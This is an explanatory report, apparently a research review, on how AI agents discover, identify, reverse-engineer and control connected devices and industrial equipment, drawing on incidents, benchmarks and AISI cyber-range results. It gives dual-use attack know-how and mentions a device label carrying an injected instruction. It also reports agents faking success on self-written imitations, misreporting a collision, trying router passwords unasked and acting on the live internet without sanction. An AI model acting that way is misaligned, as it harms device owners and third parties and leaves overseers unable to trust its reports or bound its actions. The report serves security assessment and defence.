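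Some studies report higher accuracy on narrower tasks. *Early-Stage IoT Device Identification Using Passive Network Traffic Analysis* (2026) reports up to 99% accuracy using conventional machine learning on only the first few seconds of a device's traffic. However, the test covered 37 known devices, and real homes contain products that no researcher has catalogued. Conventional methods can be much less accurate on data they weren't trained on. Mahmood and colleagues tried one whose accuracy fell from 76% on their own data to 60% on the laboratory collection. Their trained language model handled unfamiliar devices much better, naming 118 of 132 devices from vendors absent from its training examples.

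Probing services directly may give better results than watching traffic. In BLMProbe, a 2025 system, one language-model agent searches the web for information about a service's replies and another checks that the resulting labels are consistent. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) cites an accuracy of 95.86% for BLMProbe across many protocols. This figure is for recognising services, so it doesn't show how often the system would name the exact product.

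The best identification method may depend on how much traffic a program has observed. *Semantic Matching of Behavioral Primitives for MUD-Based IoT Device Identification* (Witt and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) compared observed traffic with profiles that describe which connections a device is supposed to make. Matching entries by similar meaning gave stronger evidence when there was little traffic to compare, while exact matching became stronger as observations accumulated. An agent that has just joined a network has seen little traffic, which favours the kind of loose comparison that language models are good at.

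### What an agent adds to a scanner

A scanner's output can be hundreds of lines long, and most of them are irrelevant. Language models help in reconnaissance by reading this output and picking out the relevant ports, according to *From Capabilities to Performance*. They can also interpret a reply that matches no stored pattern, such as an error message in Chinese or a settings page with a model number but no brand.

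Web search is a more mixed benefit. When Mahmood and colleagues added search results to the models' input, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts fell from 0.82 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The search results were full of marketing text, and most of the clues did not contain a brand name to search for. Karpathy's agent searched when it already had the brand name, Sonos. Web search seems much more useful for learning about a known product than for identifying an unknown one, although an agent that can refine its own searches might do better than the models in this test, which could not.

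The agent can also test its guesses. If the clues fit two devices, it can send a harmless request that only one of them would support, and if the reply rules out both, it can go back to the scan. The same model answering once would have to guess from the clues it was given. This is the main reason to expect an agent to do better, though no study described here measures how much such testing improves identification.

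An agent doesn't speed up scanning, because it runs the same scanner that a person would, and the model needs extra time to read the results. The small trained model took 0.19 seconds per device, against about 0.002 seconds for a conventional classifier. In a home with ten devices, the difference is under two seconds. For a million devices handled one after another, the model would take about two days and the classifier about 35 minutes. A large model that reasons at length would take much longer. This is another reason to use scripts for most of an internet-wide search.

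An agent can reach only the devices that the computer it runs on can reach. If the router discards messages from a scanner on that computer, it also discards the agent's.

### Where the search goes wrong

Wrong identifications can be hard to spot because language models explain them so fluently. Mahmood and colleagues' model, for example, attributed a Lenovo device to Intel and cited a company takeover that never happened. *TORCHLIGHT* (2025), a study of attacks on connected devices through the anonymity network Tor, used a language model to pick out device names in recorded replies. The model sometimes labelled irrelevant text as a device, so the researchers had it recheck its answers.

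People can also disguise a device on purpose. A landlord who hides a camera in a rented flat could give it the name of a baby monitor. Mahmood and colleagues tried such tricks, including a label with an instruction to disregard the other clues, and the model still identified the right vendor in their examples. However, in a broader test, falsifying a device's announcements changed the model's answer in 62% of cases, and falsifying the hardware prefix changed it in 59%.

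Misidentifying a device usually does little harm, because the device rejects requests it doesn't recognize. The risk is greater with a shared protocol such as Modbus, because two controllers from different makers may accept the same command but do quite different things with it.

Scans miss other devices entirely. Many routers offer a guest network that blocks visitors from the household's own devices and often from one another, so an agent on it may find only the router. Battery-powered sensors sleep most of the time and may miss every probe in a four-minute scan. Other devices use a radio system such as Zigbee and have no address on the home network, so the agent sees only the hub that connects them. An empty result is weak evidence that a home has no such devices, and an agent should report it that way.

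Scanning can also cause damage. Some network printers print pages of gibberish when a scanner sends text to the port that receives documents. Older industrial controllers may freeze or restart when they receive unexpected messages, or too many at once, and even a short interruption can stop a production line. Engineers taking inventory of such a plant often prefer to listen to existing traffic, or they probe slowly at a time agreed with the operators. An agent told only to "find the controllers" has no reason to take these precautions unless its training gives it one.

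Finally, a scan can extend beyond the owner's network. A laptop on the home Wi-Fi may also be connected to an employer's systems through a virtual private network, and a scan there is likely to alarm the security staff. A small mistake in the address range can make the scan much larger, since the next commonly used size of network has 65,534 usable addresses, 258 times as many as the home network. An agent that has failed to find a speaker might also widen the range deliberately.

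The network may also be shared, as in a student residence or a hotel. A speaker there may respond with its make, model and room name, but an agent can't tell from these whether the speaker belongs to the agent's user or to someone next door.

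## How an agent works out an undocumented interface and takes control

Once an agent has identified a lamp or a vacuum, it still has to learn which requests the device accepts, how to format them and what credentials they need. For a popular product this may take one web search, as it did for Karpathy's Sonos speakers. But many makers publish no documentation because they expect people to use the phone app. The agent then has to reverse-engineer the interface, and the difficulty depends largely on whether the device requires authentication.

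### What an agent can learn from

The maker's manual is the easiest source when there is one. Makers of industrial controllers usually publish detailed manuals because customers have to program the equipment. For household products, hobbyists often share libraries of ready-made code for controlling them. The hobbyists have already done the reverse engineering, so the agent only has to read or run the code. Libraries can go out of date when the maker updates the product.

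If there is no library, the phone app is often the best source, because it sends valid requests and so must contain the rules for composing them. Software can turn an app back into approximate source code, which is long and tedious for a person to read but suits a language model. *What You Code Is What We Prove* (2025) uses language models to translate the code of apps for Bluetooth products, such as smart locks, into formal models. These are descriptions precise enough for a program to search for security flaws.

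Recorded traffic shows requests with real values in them. If someone presses pause in the app, the message the phone sends at that moment is probably the pause request. Most apps now encrypt their traffic. The phone's owner can often still arrange to read it, but a stranger on the same Wi-Fi usually can't. If the maker offers the device's built-in software, or firmware, for download, it can also reveal requests that the app never sends, such as those for maintenance.

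Human researchers combine these sources. For *Security and Privacy Analysis of Tile's Location Tracking Protocol* (2025), a study of Bluetooth tags for finding lost keys, the researchers recovered the code of Tile's Android app, logged the Bluetooth messages between phone and tag, and decrypted the traffic between their own phone and Tile's servers. The code shows everything the app could send, and the recordings show which of those messages it sends in practice.

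### Guess, test, observe, revise

The agent can also learn the interface by sending the device requests and reading the replies. Suppose it has found an unfamiliar lamp that answers web requests without a login. It first requests the lamp's status, which should change nothing. The reply includes a setting called "bright" with a value of 40. The agent guesses that this is the brightness and tries to set it to 45. The lamp rejects the request because the request doesn't specify how long the change should take. The agent adds a duration, the lamp accepts the new request, and a second status check returns 45. A careful agent would then restore the original value.

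An agent can work out an undocumented interface quickly because the device's responses help it correct wrong guesses. Suppose a request has three unknown parts, each with ten plausible values. If the device reports which part is wrong, the agent can find the right values one part at a time, in at most 30 attempts. If the device reports only success or failure, the agent may have to try up to 1,000 combinations. If the device checks for a password first, an agent without one gets the same refusal for every guess and learns nothing about the interface.

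Some open devices may ignore a malformed message without replying, so the agent can't tell whether the format or the address was wrong. Modbus controllers reply, but only with unlabelled numbers. Even when a device accepts a request, that doesn't prove anything happened. A lamp, for example, may report a brightness of 45 with no bulb in it, and the agent needs a camera or a person in the room to find out.

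### The DJI Romo vacuums

Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation 5 controller. He used Claude Code to reverse-engineer how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and built a remote-control app. When the app connected, thousands of vacuums belonging to other people also responded, according to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* (2026).

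Each Romo reported to a message broker in DJI's cloud every three seconds. To connect, Azdoufal's app presented his own vacuum's token, a secret string that identifies an approved device or user. Authentication worked, because the broker accepted the token as genuine, but authorisation was missing. The broker should have limited him to messages about his own vacuum. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, explains that the broker had no access rules for individual topics, so anyone with a valid token could receive every device's messages. In principle, any Romo owner could have done the same.

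DJI told The Verge that traffic between the vacuums and the server had always been encrypted, but encryption protects messages only from people outside the connection. Azdoufal was an accepted participant, so the broker delivered the messages to him in readable form.

The published counts differ because they cover different things. During a live demonstration for The Verge on 10 February, Azdoufal's laptop catalogued 6,700 devices in 24 countries in nine minutes and collected more than 100,000 messages. "Roughly 7,000" is the rounded number of vacuums. The total exceeds 10,000 only if it includes DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers. All these figures count devices that were reporting at the time, so they don't show how many Romos DJI had sold.

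The messages included serial numbers, the room each vacuum was cleaning, obstacles it had met and when it would return to its charger. Azdoufal could also produce floor plans and estimate the vacuums' locations from their IP addresses. The reporter wondered whether the AI had hallucinated the robots, and gave Azdoufal the serial number of a colleague's review unit to check. Azdoufal correctly reported that the vacuum was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and within minutes had an accurate floor plan of the home.

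Evidence for remote control and live video is less direct. Azdoufal said he had tested both with a friend. DJI had blocked this access by the time of the demonstration, and he could not drive the review unit or use its camera and microphone. The reporter did see him open his own vacuum's video without its security PIN. Gonzague Dambricourt, an IT executive in France, said a limited version of the app had shown him his own Romo's camera feed before he had paired the vacuum.

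About half an hour before the demonstration, DJI told The Verge that it had fixed the problem the previous week. It later acknowledged that its first patch, on 8 February, had not reached every server, and that a second on 10 February completed the fix. By the next morning, Azdoufal's app could not reach any vacuums, including his own. In *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI says it found the flaw itself in late January, before two independent researchers reported it. Azdoufal doubts this. DJI also says it found no evidence that customer data was misused and that most of the activity came from researchers' tests.

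The February patches did not fix the PIN problem or another flaw that The Verge considered too serious to describe. DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) reports that DJI fixed the PIN problem by late February, promised a broader upgrade within a month and paid an unnamed researcher $30,000. Azdoufal showed The Verge the email about the payment. The Romo had the flaw despite already holding three security certifications. TechRadar's *DJI's second-gen Romo robot vacuum* says its successor has new privacy measures.

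Claude Code worked out the protocol and helped write software that used it. Android Authority reports that it analysed DJI's app, while PC Gamer reports that it analysed traffic between the vacuum and the servers. It may have done both. Azdoufal chose the goal, supplied a vacuum and an account, and decided to report what he found. He says he extracted the token, but the articles don't make clear how much help he had. Neither he nor the AI had to bypass any protection to reach the other vacuums, because DJI's server sent those vacuums' data to anyone with a token.

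Lichtenberg (2026) argues in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that tools like Claude Code make such discoveries easier for people with less technical knowledge. That is plausible, but Azdoufal's case is weak evidence for it because he is a software engineer. Meari, which supplies cameras and cloud services to more than 300 brands, made the same underlying mistake as DJI. Forkast reports that an audit presented at the DEF CON 34 security conference found that Meari had a broker without access rules for individual devices. Meari has 1.1 million registered devices in 118 countries.

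### A week of work on another vacuum

An owner with a similar goal had a much harder time with a different vacuum, the 3i G10+, which costs about €400. In *I cracked a robot vacuum's API in a week*, Sciuca describes wanting to show the battery level on a home-made dashboard. The project took five evenings, with Claude reading the app's recovered code and writing analysis scripts.

The vacuum's cloud service accepted only requests with a valid signature, a short code that the app computes from the request and a secret. Sciuca and Claude worked out the calculation and checked that it reproduced the signatures on all 18 requests they had recorded. The map and the camera credentials were encrypted, and Sciuca obtained them by observing the official app as it decrypted them.

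Even then, the broker let Sciuca's software read data but silently discarded its commands, because only the official app had a session tied to the vacuum. Sciuca gained control by having software press the buttons in the official app on a phone. A stranger could not use this method without a phone linked to that vacuum. Sciuca doesn't report seeing anyone else's device.

Both owners had an AI coding agent, a vacuum and a legitimate account. The 3i service checked the account's permissions more thoroughly, which made that project take longer and limited it to one vacuum. Sciuca concludes that reverse engineering now requires more patience than skill. This may be too optimistic, since Sciuca evidently knew how to set up the analysis, and people whose projects fail rarely write about them.

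### Four levels of control

"Taking control" of a device can mean several things. The table uses a robot vacuum as the example.

| What the intruder can do | Example | Physical harm it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Read data | See the camera picture, floor plan and cleaning times | None directly, but it can help a burglar or stalker |
| Send commands | Start, stop or steer the vacuum | Collisions, falls, frightened pets |
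| Change settings | Remove a no-go area, schedule a night run, change the PIN | The same, after the intruder has gone and with the owner perhaps locked out |
| Run new software | Replace the program that controls the motors | Anything the hardware doesn't prevent, including permanent failure |

Access at one level doesn't guarantee access at the next. Sciuca could read from the broker but not send commands through it. The debug interface on cheap TV boxes lets an intruder read data, send commands, change settings and install software. The Romo flaw exposed data and, according to Azdoufal, allowed commands. None of the reports describes anyone changing another owner's settings or installing software. Commands alone can be frightening. According to The Verge, hackers in 2024 used Ecovacs robot vacuums to chase pets and shout racist slurs.

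Replacing the software is the most serious level of control over any one device, because many safety limits are software. A heater's program may cap its temperature, and an intruder who replaces the program removes that cap. A thermal fuse would still cut the power, since no program controls it. The new software can also hide the intrusion from the owner.

The type of device can matter more than the level of control. One command to a pump in a chemical plant could hurt people, while complete control of a digital photo frame allows little physical damage.

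### How well language models reverse-engineer

*SEMPRE* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a language model can work out a protocol's message format. A message is a row of bytes, and the model first has to find which bytes belong together as a field. For example, the first two bytes might form one number. It then has to infer each field's data type, such as a number or text, and its function, such as specifying a command or the length of what follows.

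The system runs each message through a program that can parse the protocol, and records which bytes the program uses together. The model then proposes possible fields, rejects those that conflict with this evidence, and labels the rest. It keeps its highest-confidence labels and uses them to revise the others. For instance, a field that gives the length of the next field also shows where that field ends.

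The table gives average F1 scores on eight established protocols, including Modbus. F1 combines the share of a system's answers that were right with the share of the true items it found, and a perfect score is 1. BinPRE is an earlier tool that uses fixed rules, and o3 is the OpenAI model that SEMPRE uses.

| System | Fields | Data types | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BinPRE | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
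| o3 alone | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| o3 alone, told to ignore what it knew of the protocols | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| SEMPRE | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| SEMPRE, told to ignore what it knew of the protocols | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

SEMPRE did far better than the older tool but still missed a quarter of the fields, finding 4,822 of 6,465. The last row is the most relevant to an undocumented device. When the model was told to ignore its prior knowledge, the system still found most fields, but its scores for what they meant fell sharply. An agent in this position might know that a message contains a one-byte number but not whether the number sets the speed or the direction. Telling a model to ignore what it knows is an imperfect test, however. The scores for o3 alone also varied a lot. On two protocols, it scored below 0.5 for fields in a pilot but 0.80 and 0.70 in the main comparison.

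Repeating the cycle helped mainly with meaning. In a smaller test by Xu and colleagues, it raised the score for functions from 0.58 to 0.74 but left the score for fields at 0.76. SEMPRE does not send test messages to a live device, which an agent facing an open interface can do. An older system, DynPRE, does send them but has no language model, and the team's reconstruction of it averaged only 0.35 for fields. The team did not test the two methods together, so the benefit of combining them is unknown.

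Hasui and colleagues report better results on the Mirai botnet, where a language model recovered all 20 core elements of the protocol from the finished program. But the model may have seen Mirai's leaked source code in training.

Agents do worse on whole programs. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) tested them on programs of realistic size that were absent from the models' training data and protected against analysis. GPT-5.6-Sol fully solved 31.5% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9%. The developers of both have since released newer models, so these figures probably understate what is possible now. *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) used small puzzle programs that accept only a correct input. With three attempts at each, the best agent solved five of the six harder puzzles the researchers had generated, but only three of eight existing public ones.

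*ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test of agents on firmware. It gave agents only the catalogue number of a known flaw in a router, camera or similar product. The agent had to find the right firmware, unpack it, locate the faulty program, get it running without the device and trigger the flaw. Five models tried all 30 flaws three times each, for a total of 450 runs. At least one of the three attempts succeeded in 8 of the 150 combinations of model and flaw, or 5.3%.

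They averaged 13.9 out of 15 points for gathering information but only 3.7 out of 20 for getting the program to run. An agent that can reach the real device doesn't need this second step, so 5.3% is a poor guide to how often it could operate a speaker on its own network. Authentication flaws were also the hardest to locate in the firmware, because a missing check is "an absence of code that no string search can find". On a live device, the missing check is easy to notice because a request without a login succeeds.

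Other studies are more positive. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (2025) presents FirmHive, a system whose agents create more agents as the analysis proceeds, and concludes that such agents can approach or reach expert level in firmware analysis. *Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning* (2026) reports that its automated system found 35 flaws in how products from 28 vendors manage access, 30 of them previously unknown. This result shows that automated analysis can find real flaws, but not how many it missed.

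### Where the process breaks down

Encryption and signed requests hinder a stranger more than an owner, because the owner's app has to hold the keys or be able to obtain them. If every copy of an app contains the same secret, one person can extract and publish it, and anyone can then sign valid requests. If each device has its own key, extracting one gives access to only that device, provided the server checks which device the key belongs to. A key is harder to extract if it is stored in a chip designed never to release it, and without the key a language model can't produce a valid signature, even if it has worked out the whole protocol.

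Makers can also scramble their code to make it harder to analyse, but the evidence on whether this stops agents is mixed. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026), a review, cites a study in which each of two common scrambling methods cut the success rate of recovering source code by more than 70%. *HWRE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on chip designs, found that scrambling without a secret key did not slow them. That was a pilot with two agents and four basic tasks, on chips rather than phone apps, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it does suggest that makers shouldn't rely on scrambling alone.

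Encrypted firmware stopped many agents in *ReproBench*. For one D-Link flaw, only 4 of 15 runs recognised that decrypting the firmware required a special tool. Agents also gave up too early. In another case, 14 of 15 runs assumed a Xiaomi firmware file was unavailable, though it was free to download.

Many of these agents then appeared to succeed without ever running the real software. In 45.3% of all runs, they wrote a program that imitated the flaw and demonstrated the attack on that program. An agent could likewise report that it can control the heating when it can't, so the owner would need to check whether the radiator responds.

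Wrong assumptions can also cause damage once an agent has real control. When Sciuca let Claude drive the vacuum, it moved forward for 0.3 seconds, hit the underside of a couch and took six minutes to recover. The summary at the top of Sciuca's post lists zero crashes despite this collision. Claude had also assumed the battery was full because the vacuum had been on its dock for five hours, but the charge was 30%. It judged that a closed door was open, with a stated confidence of 0.75.

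A small vacuum can survive such mistakes, but other equipment may not. An agent that sends a Fahrenheit temperature to a heater expecting Celsius could request far too much heat, and the result depends on whether the heater has its own limit. Installing firmware meant for a slightly different version of a device can leave the device unable to start. Even a valid setting can do harm if it is written repeatedly, because some memory chips wear out after about 100,000 writes. An agent that saved a new value to the same place on such a chip every second would reach that limit in 28 hours, and every reply until then could report success.

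## Tests of AI agents against connected devices

Azdoufal and Sciuca each worked on one model of vacuum, so their projects can't show how often an agent would succeed. Measuring that requires running the same task many times, counting the failures and recording how much help the agent had. Several teams have now tried this, mostly on simulated equipment. Their results range from complete failure to complete success, and much of the difference comes from what the testers asked the agents to do and what they gave them to work with.

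### What a sound test has to measure

A good test gives separate scores for finding the device, identifying it, learning its interface and controlling it, because a single success rate doesn't show where an agent fails. It also has to cover all four steps, because testing only the last would overstate how often the agent succeeds overall. For example, an agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would score 90% on the last step but complete all four in only 66% of cases (0.9^4), if success at one step doesn't affect the chances at the next.

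An agent's reported success rate is higher if the tester allows retries and counts any success. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 30%, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. A tester could truthfully report either 30% or 97%, so readers need to know how many attempts the figure covers.

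The table combines the two effects.

| Success rate at each step | All four steps, no retries | All four steps, one retry allowed at each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 32% |
| 80% | 41% | 85% |
| 90% | 66% | 96% |
| 95% | 81% | 99% |

An agent can retry a step only if it notices that the step failed. If it mistakes a thermostat for a speaker and discovers this only when the final command fails, it has to start again. Retrying the whole process once raises the success rate from 66% to 88%, which is well below the 96% in the table.

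Attempts are rarely independent. Suppose an agent can always control half the devices in a test and never the other half. Its average success rate is 50%. A formula that assumes independent attempts predicts 99.9% after ten attempts, but the true rate stays at 50%. *ReproBench* had this kind of failure when 14 of 15 runs made the same wrong assumption about a Xiaomi file. On real equipment, a failed attempt can also make later ones fail, for instance if a camera blocks new logins after five wrong passwords.

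Testers also need to report any help they gave the agent, because it removes part of the task. They may have supplied the device's address, its make and model, a working password, suitable tools, or a hint when the agent was stuck. Karpathy, for example, told his agent to look for Sonos speakers.

The time and cost of a test show who could afford to repeat it. They also matter when interpreting a failure, because the agent may simply have run out of time or money. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that standard tests may now underestimate what the best models can do because they limit how long an agent can work, for example by capping its number of steps.

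Tests need to score side effects separately, because an agent can achieve its goal and still leave the heating off. The test environment also has to keep the agent from acting on outside systems. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes an AISI finding that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge.

Finally, someone other than the agent has to confirm the result. In nearly half the runs of *ReproBench*, the agent demonstrated its attack on an imitation it had written itself. The tester must confirm different things depending on the question. For example, controlling a device would be only a first stage in the self-copying that Anthropic has studied. Barrett (2026), in *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, reports that small models may be months away from self-copying.

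A survey by He and colleagues found that most benchmarks record only success or failure, which can't distinguish skill from familiarity with the test. One benchmark in the survey, CTFusion, detected 71 cases of memorisation, and success fell by 29% once these were removed. Another, PentestEval, scores the stages of an attack separately across 346 tasks. The average score was 0.41, and agents did worst at making decisions. He and colleagues also conclude that targets modelled on hacking contests tend to overstate what agents can do in real networks.

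### VEXA-IoT and its 95% success rate

Swinea and colleagues tested VEXA-IoT, a system of two agents that use OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.1. The first agent scans the target's ports, looks up known flaws in the services it finds and plans the attacks, putting any that yield a password before those that need one. The second agent selects a tool or a published program for each attack and runs it. The first agent then checks the result and, if the attack failed, passes on the error so that the second can try a different approach.

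The main target was IoTGoat, deliberately flawed router software that the security organisation OWASP publishes for teaching. The second target, Metasploitable2, is a general-purpose computer system that is also vulnerable by design. Both ran as virtual machines (simulated computers), so the test involved no physical devices.

Ten attacks on IoTGoat, each run 20 times, succeeded in 189 of 200 runs (94.5%). Three attacks on Metasploitable2, also run 20 times each, succeeded in 58 of 60 runs (96.7%). Across both targets, 247 of 260 runs succeeded (95.0%).

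| Attack | Successes | Causes of failure | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover a preset password | 18 of 20 | 2 faulty commands | 139 seconds |
| Open a new way in through an unprotected network service | 16 of 20 | 2 refusals, 2 faulty commands | 28 seconds |
| Shut down the router's name-lookup service | 16 of 20 | 3 refusals, 1 faulty command | 38 seconds |
| Intercept an administrator's login | 19 of 20 | 1 invented result | 16 seconds |
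| Connect to an access point left open by the developers | 20 of 20 | None | 46 seconds |
| The other five attacks on IoTGoat | 100 of 100 | None | 13 to 102 seconds |
| Three attacks on Metasploitable2 | 58 of 60 | 2 refusals | 15 to 38 seconds |

Swinea and colleagues write that seven of the ten IoTGoat attacks always succeeded, but their detailed results show six. Even 20 successes in 20 runs don't prove that an attack always works, since one that works 86% of the time has about a 5% chance of the same result. The agents could also retry within a run, so if any retries worked, the 95% success rate is higher than the rate for first tries.

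In 7 of the 13 failures, the model refused to help with an attack. If all seven had succeeded, the total would have been 254 of 260, or 97.7%. The measured rate of 95% may therefore slightly understate how often an intruder would succeed with a model that doesn't refuse.

The attacks were quick and used few tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies measure and charge for use. On average, each attack used fewer than 1,500. All ten IoTGoat attacks took 8 minutes 31 seconds when run one after another, or about 3 minutes 50 seconds when the system ran independent attacks at the same time.

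### Why 95% doesn't apply to homes

The researchers gave the system the target's address, so the test did not cover finding the device. They also supplied the tools and described in the instructions what each could do. An ordinary port scanner identified the software, and a public database listed known flaws and programs that exploit them. The agents still had to choose among these programs and run them correctly, but they did not have to learn an undocumented interface. The 95% therefore mainly measures performance on the last of the four steps.

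The testbed also contained a flaw for every attack to exploit. IoTGoat covers nine of the ten categories in OWASP's list of common weaknesses in connected devices, while a recently bought speaker or camera may have one of these weaknesses or none. The testbed included a client computer whose user logged in to the router over an unencrypted connection, which gave the agents a password to intercept. In a home, an intruder might wait weeks for an owner to open the router's settings page, and the connection might be encrypted.

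The model may also have known the target. IoTGoat has been public since 2019, and in a sample of output that Swinea and colleagues print, the agent names IoTGoat and mentions the type of flaw the exercise is meant to teach. It may have learned this from published solutions or picked up the name from its instructions. Either way, the agent had a clue that it would not get from an owner's TV box.

The developers left an access point open without a password, and the agents connected to it in all 20 runs. This is the most relevant result for unauthenticated devices. It suggests that an agent can easily use an open interface once it knows where it is and what kind of connection it accepts. Six of the other attacks needed a password, which the agents usually obtained from an earlier attack.

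Swinea and colleagues did not count damage against an attack. The attack on the name-lookup service succeeded only if the service stayed down until someone restarted it. In a home, that outage would stop most websites and apps from working for everyone who relied on the router. Another attack erased the router's logs, which would have shown the owner what had happened.

### ALIoTh, a design without results

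Pironti and colleagues describe the ALIoTh design and a plan for testing it. They report no results, because their experiments were still under way when they wrote the paper.

ALIoTh separates planning from execution more strictly than VEXA-IoT does. Its planning agent is not allowed to run tools. It writes a list of tasks and hands each to an executing agent that specialises in one phase of an attack and has its own reference material. Another agent searches the web and vulnerability databases for information about the client's devices. All of them write to a shared record, so a password found on one device can help with the next.

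Other work provides some evidence for separating planning from writing commands. Pironti and colleagues cite Incalmo, a system in which the model plans in general terms and specialist agents turn each action into commands. In tests on ten simulated networks of Linux computers, small models using Incalmo succeeded fully in up to half the scenarios and outperformed larger models without it. However, these were ordinary computers, and a connected device may accept only a few poorly documented requests.

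The planned test uses a camera with old software and a default password, a smart plug that runs commands hidden in web requests, and a gateway whose message broker accepts anonymous users. These targets are closer to a home than IoTGoat is, and the gateway is truly unauthenticated. But all three have known weaknesses, and the agents get each device's make, model and software version from the client's inventory. Even a perfect score would therefore not show how well ALIoTh finds and identifies devices. Pironti and colleagues say software could automate the inventory, but they leave this out of their work.

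The planned measurements are success rate, tokens used, and the time it takes to run code on a device, open a command line and gain administrator rights. Those times suit a conventional penetration test, but they could miss the main danger of an open gateway, because a stranger can send commands through it without running code on it.

The plan also has no measure of side effects, although the design includes several precautions against them. The system prompts a person before high-impact operations such as firmware changes, and a fixed rule outside the model blocks attacks that could disrupt critical equipment. Testers could learn a lot by counting how often these precautions activate and how often they miss something.

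### A journalist's household

In 2026, WIRED journalist Will Knight tested an agent on ordinary products by giving it access to his home network for a few days. The agent used a powerful open-weight model without the usual safeguards, so it did not refuse requests to look for weaknesses.

The agent found about a dozen devices within moments. It reported that anyone on the network could log in to the printer, and that several devices needed new firmware. It also found that his Wiim stereo required no authentication. The agent could read the name of the last song played, and told him that anyone on the network could choose the music or change the volume.

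The agent completed the first two steps for the stereo, and at least part of the third, without help from Knight. He doesn't describe the agent changing the music, so his account shows that it could read data but not that it could control the device. He also doesn't give a complete list of his devices, so we don't know how many the agent missed. Still, his test was more realistic than those in the two research projects in that the targets were products he happened to own and he didn't have to tell the agent which brands to look for.

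The agent had more trouble with a computer running Linux, which it first judged fairly secure. When Knight asked it to log in, it guessed a valid username from the names of other machines, but the obvious passwords it tried didn't work. It offered to try passwords in bulk, and Knight told it to stop. It then found a login key stored on Knight's own computer, used it to get in, and started searching for a password that would give it full control of the Linux computer.

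The agent succeeded only because it happened to be running on a computer that the Linux machine already trusted. A stranger's agent on the same Wi-Fi would not have had that computer's key. But an intruder who took over a household laptop would have it, and so would an agent that followed malicious instructions while working for the owner.

Hours later, Knight asked the agent only whether it could see any new machines. It found the router and, without being asked, tried several common administrator passwords. On somebody else's network, those attempts could have been a crime. The agent also advised updating the firmware, securing the printer and putting smart speakers on a guest network.

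### Networks with industrial equipment

AISI runs its larger tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network and requires 32 steps from reconnaissance to full takeover. Another, called Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

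AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It never completed Cooling Tower. AISI cautions that this doesn't necessarily make the model bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck at an early step, in the part of the network made up of ordinary computers, and the later steps weren't measured.

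A newer version of the same model did better within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only 10 attempts, the true success rate on Cooling Tower could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, though even 30% may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

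Each attempt on a range could use up to 100 million tokens, more than 60,000 times the average for the VEXA-IoT attack that used the most. The scale differs because an agent on a range has to find its way through a whole network, while VEXA-IoT's agents attacked one machine with published flaws. AISI expects that a larger token budget would further improve the results on the ranges.

These ranges are easier than real networks. The agent starts with access to the network, which an outsider would first have to gain. Nobody is defending it, and the agent isn't penalised for setting off alarms. Even a simple defence can make a large difference. In PACEbench, a 2025 benchmark listed by He and colleagues, every agent scored zero on tasks protected by a web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious requests, though those agents were much weaker than today's.

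Newer models can handle better-protected networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers AISI's hardest cyber range so far, which has stronger security controls and no route planted by its designers. The two OpenAI models named in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same performance.

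Zero Energy is weak evidence about attacks on machinery, despite its name, because Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes it as the IT network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research. The result matters for factories mainly because intruders often have to cross the office network to reach the controllers, and Mythos Preview was stuck on the office network in April. Modbus controllers accept messages without a login.

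### Tests that moved equipment or disturbed it

The consulting firm Booz Allen tested agents on real industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios, although the systems were unfamiliar to them. They adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment within minutes. In one case, they got from a break-in at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

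Booz Allen's test is stronger evidence than a simulation, because a turning motor is clear evidence that an agent controlled physical equipment. The test also covers more of the process than VEXA-IoT, since the agents had to work out unfamiliar systems. But eight scenarios can't represent the variety of real plants, and the number of objectives met doesn't show how many attempts the agents took. Booz Allen also sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the threat is serious.

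A test of industrial agents should distinguish disruption, which can be easy, from precise control. An agent that writes random values to a controller will probably move something sooner or later, but overfilling a particular tank also requires knowledge of the plant.

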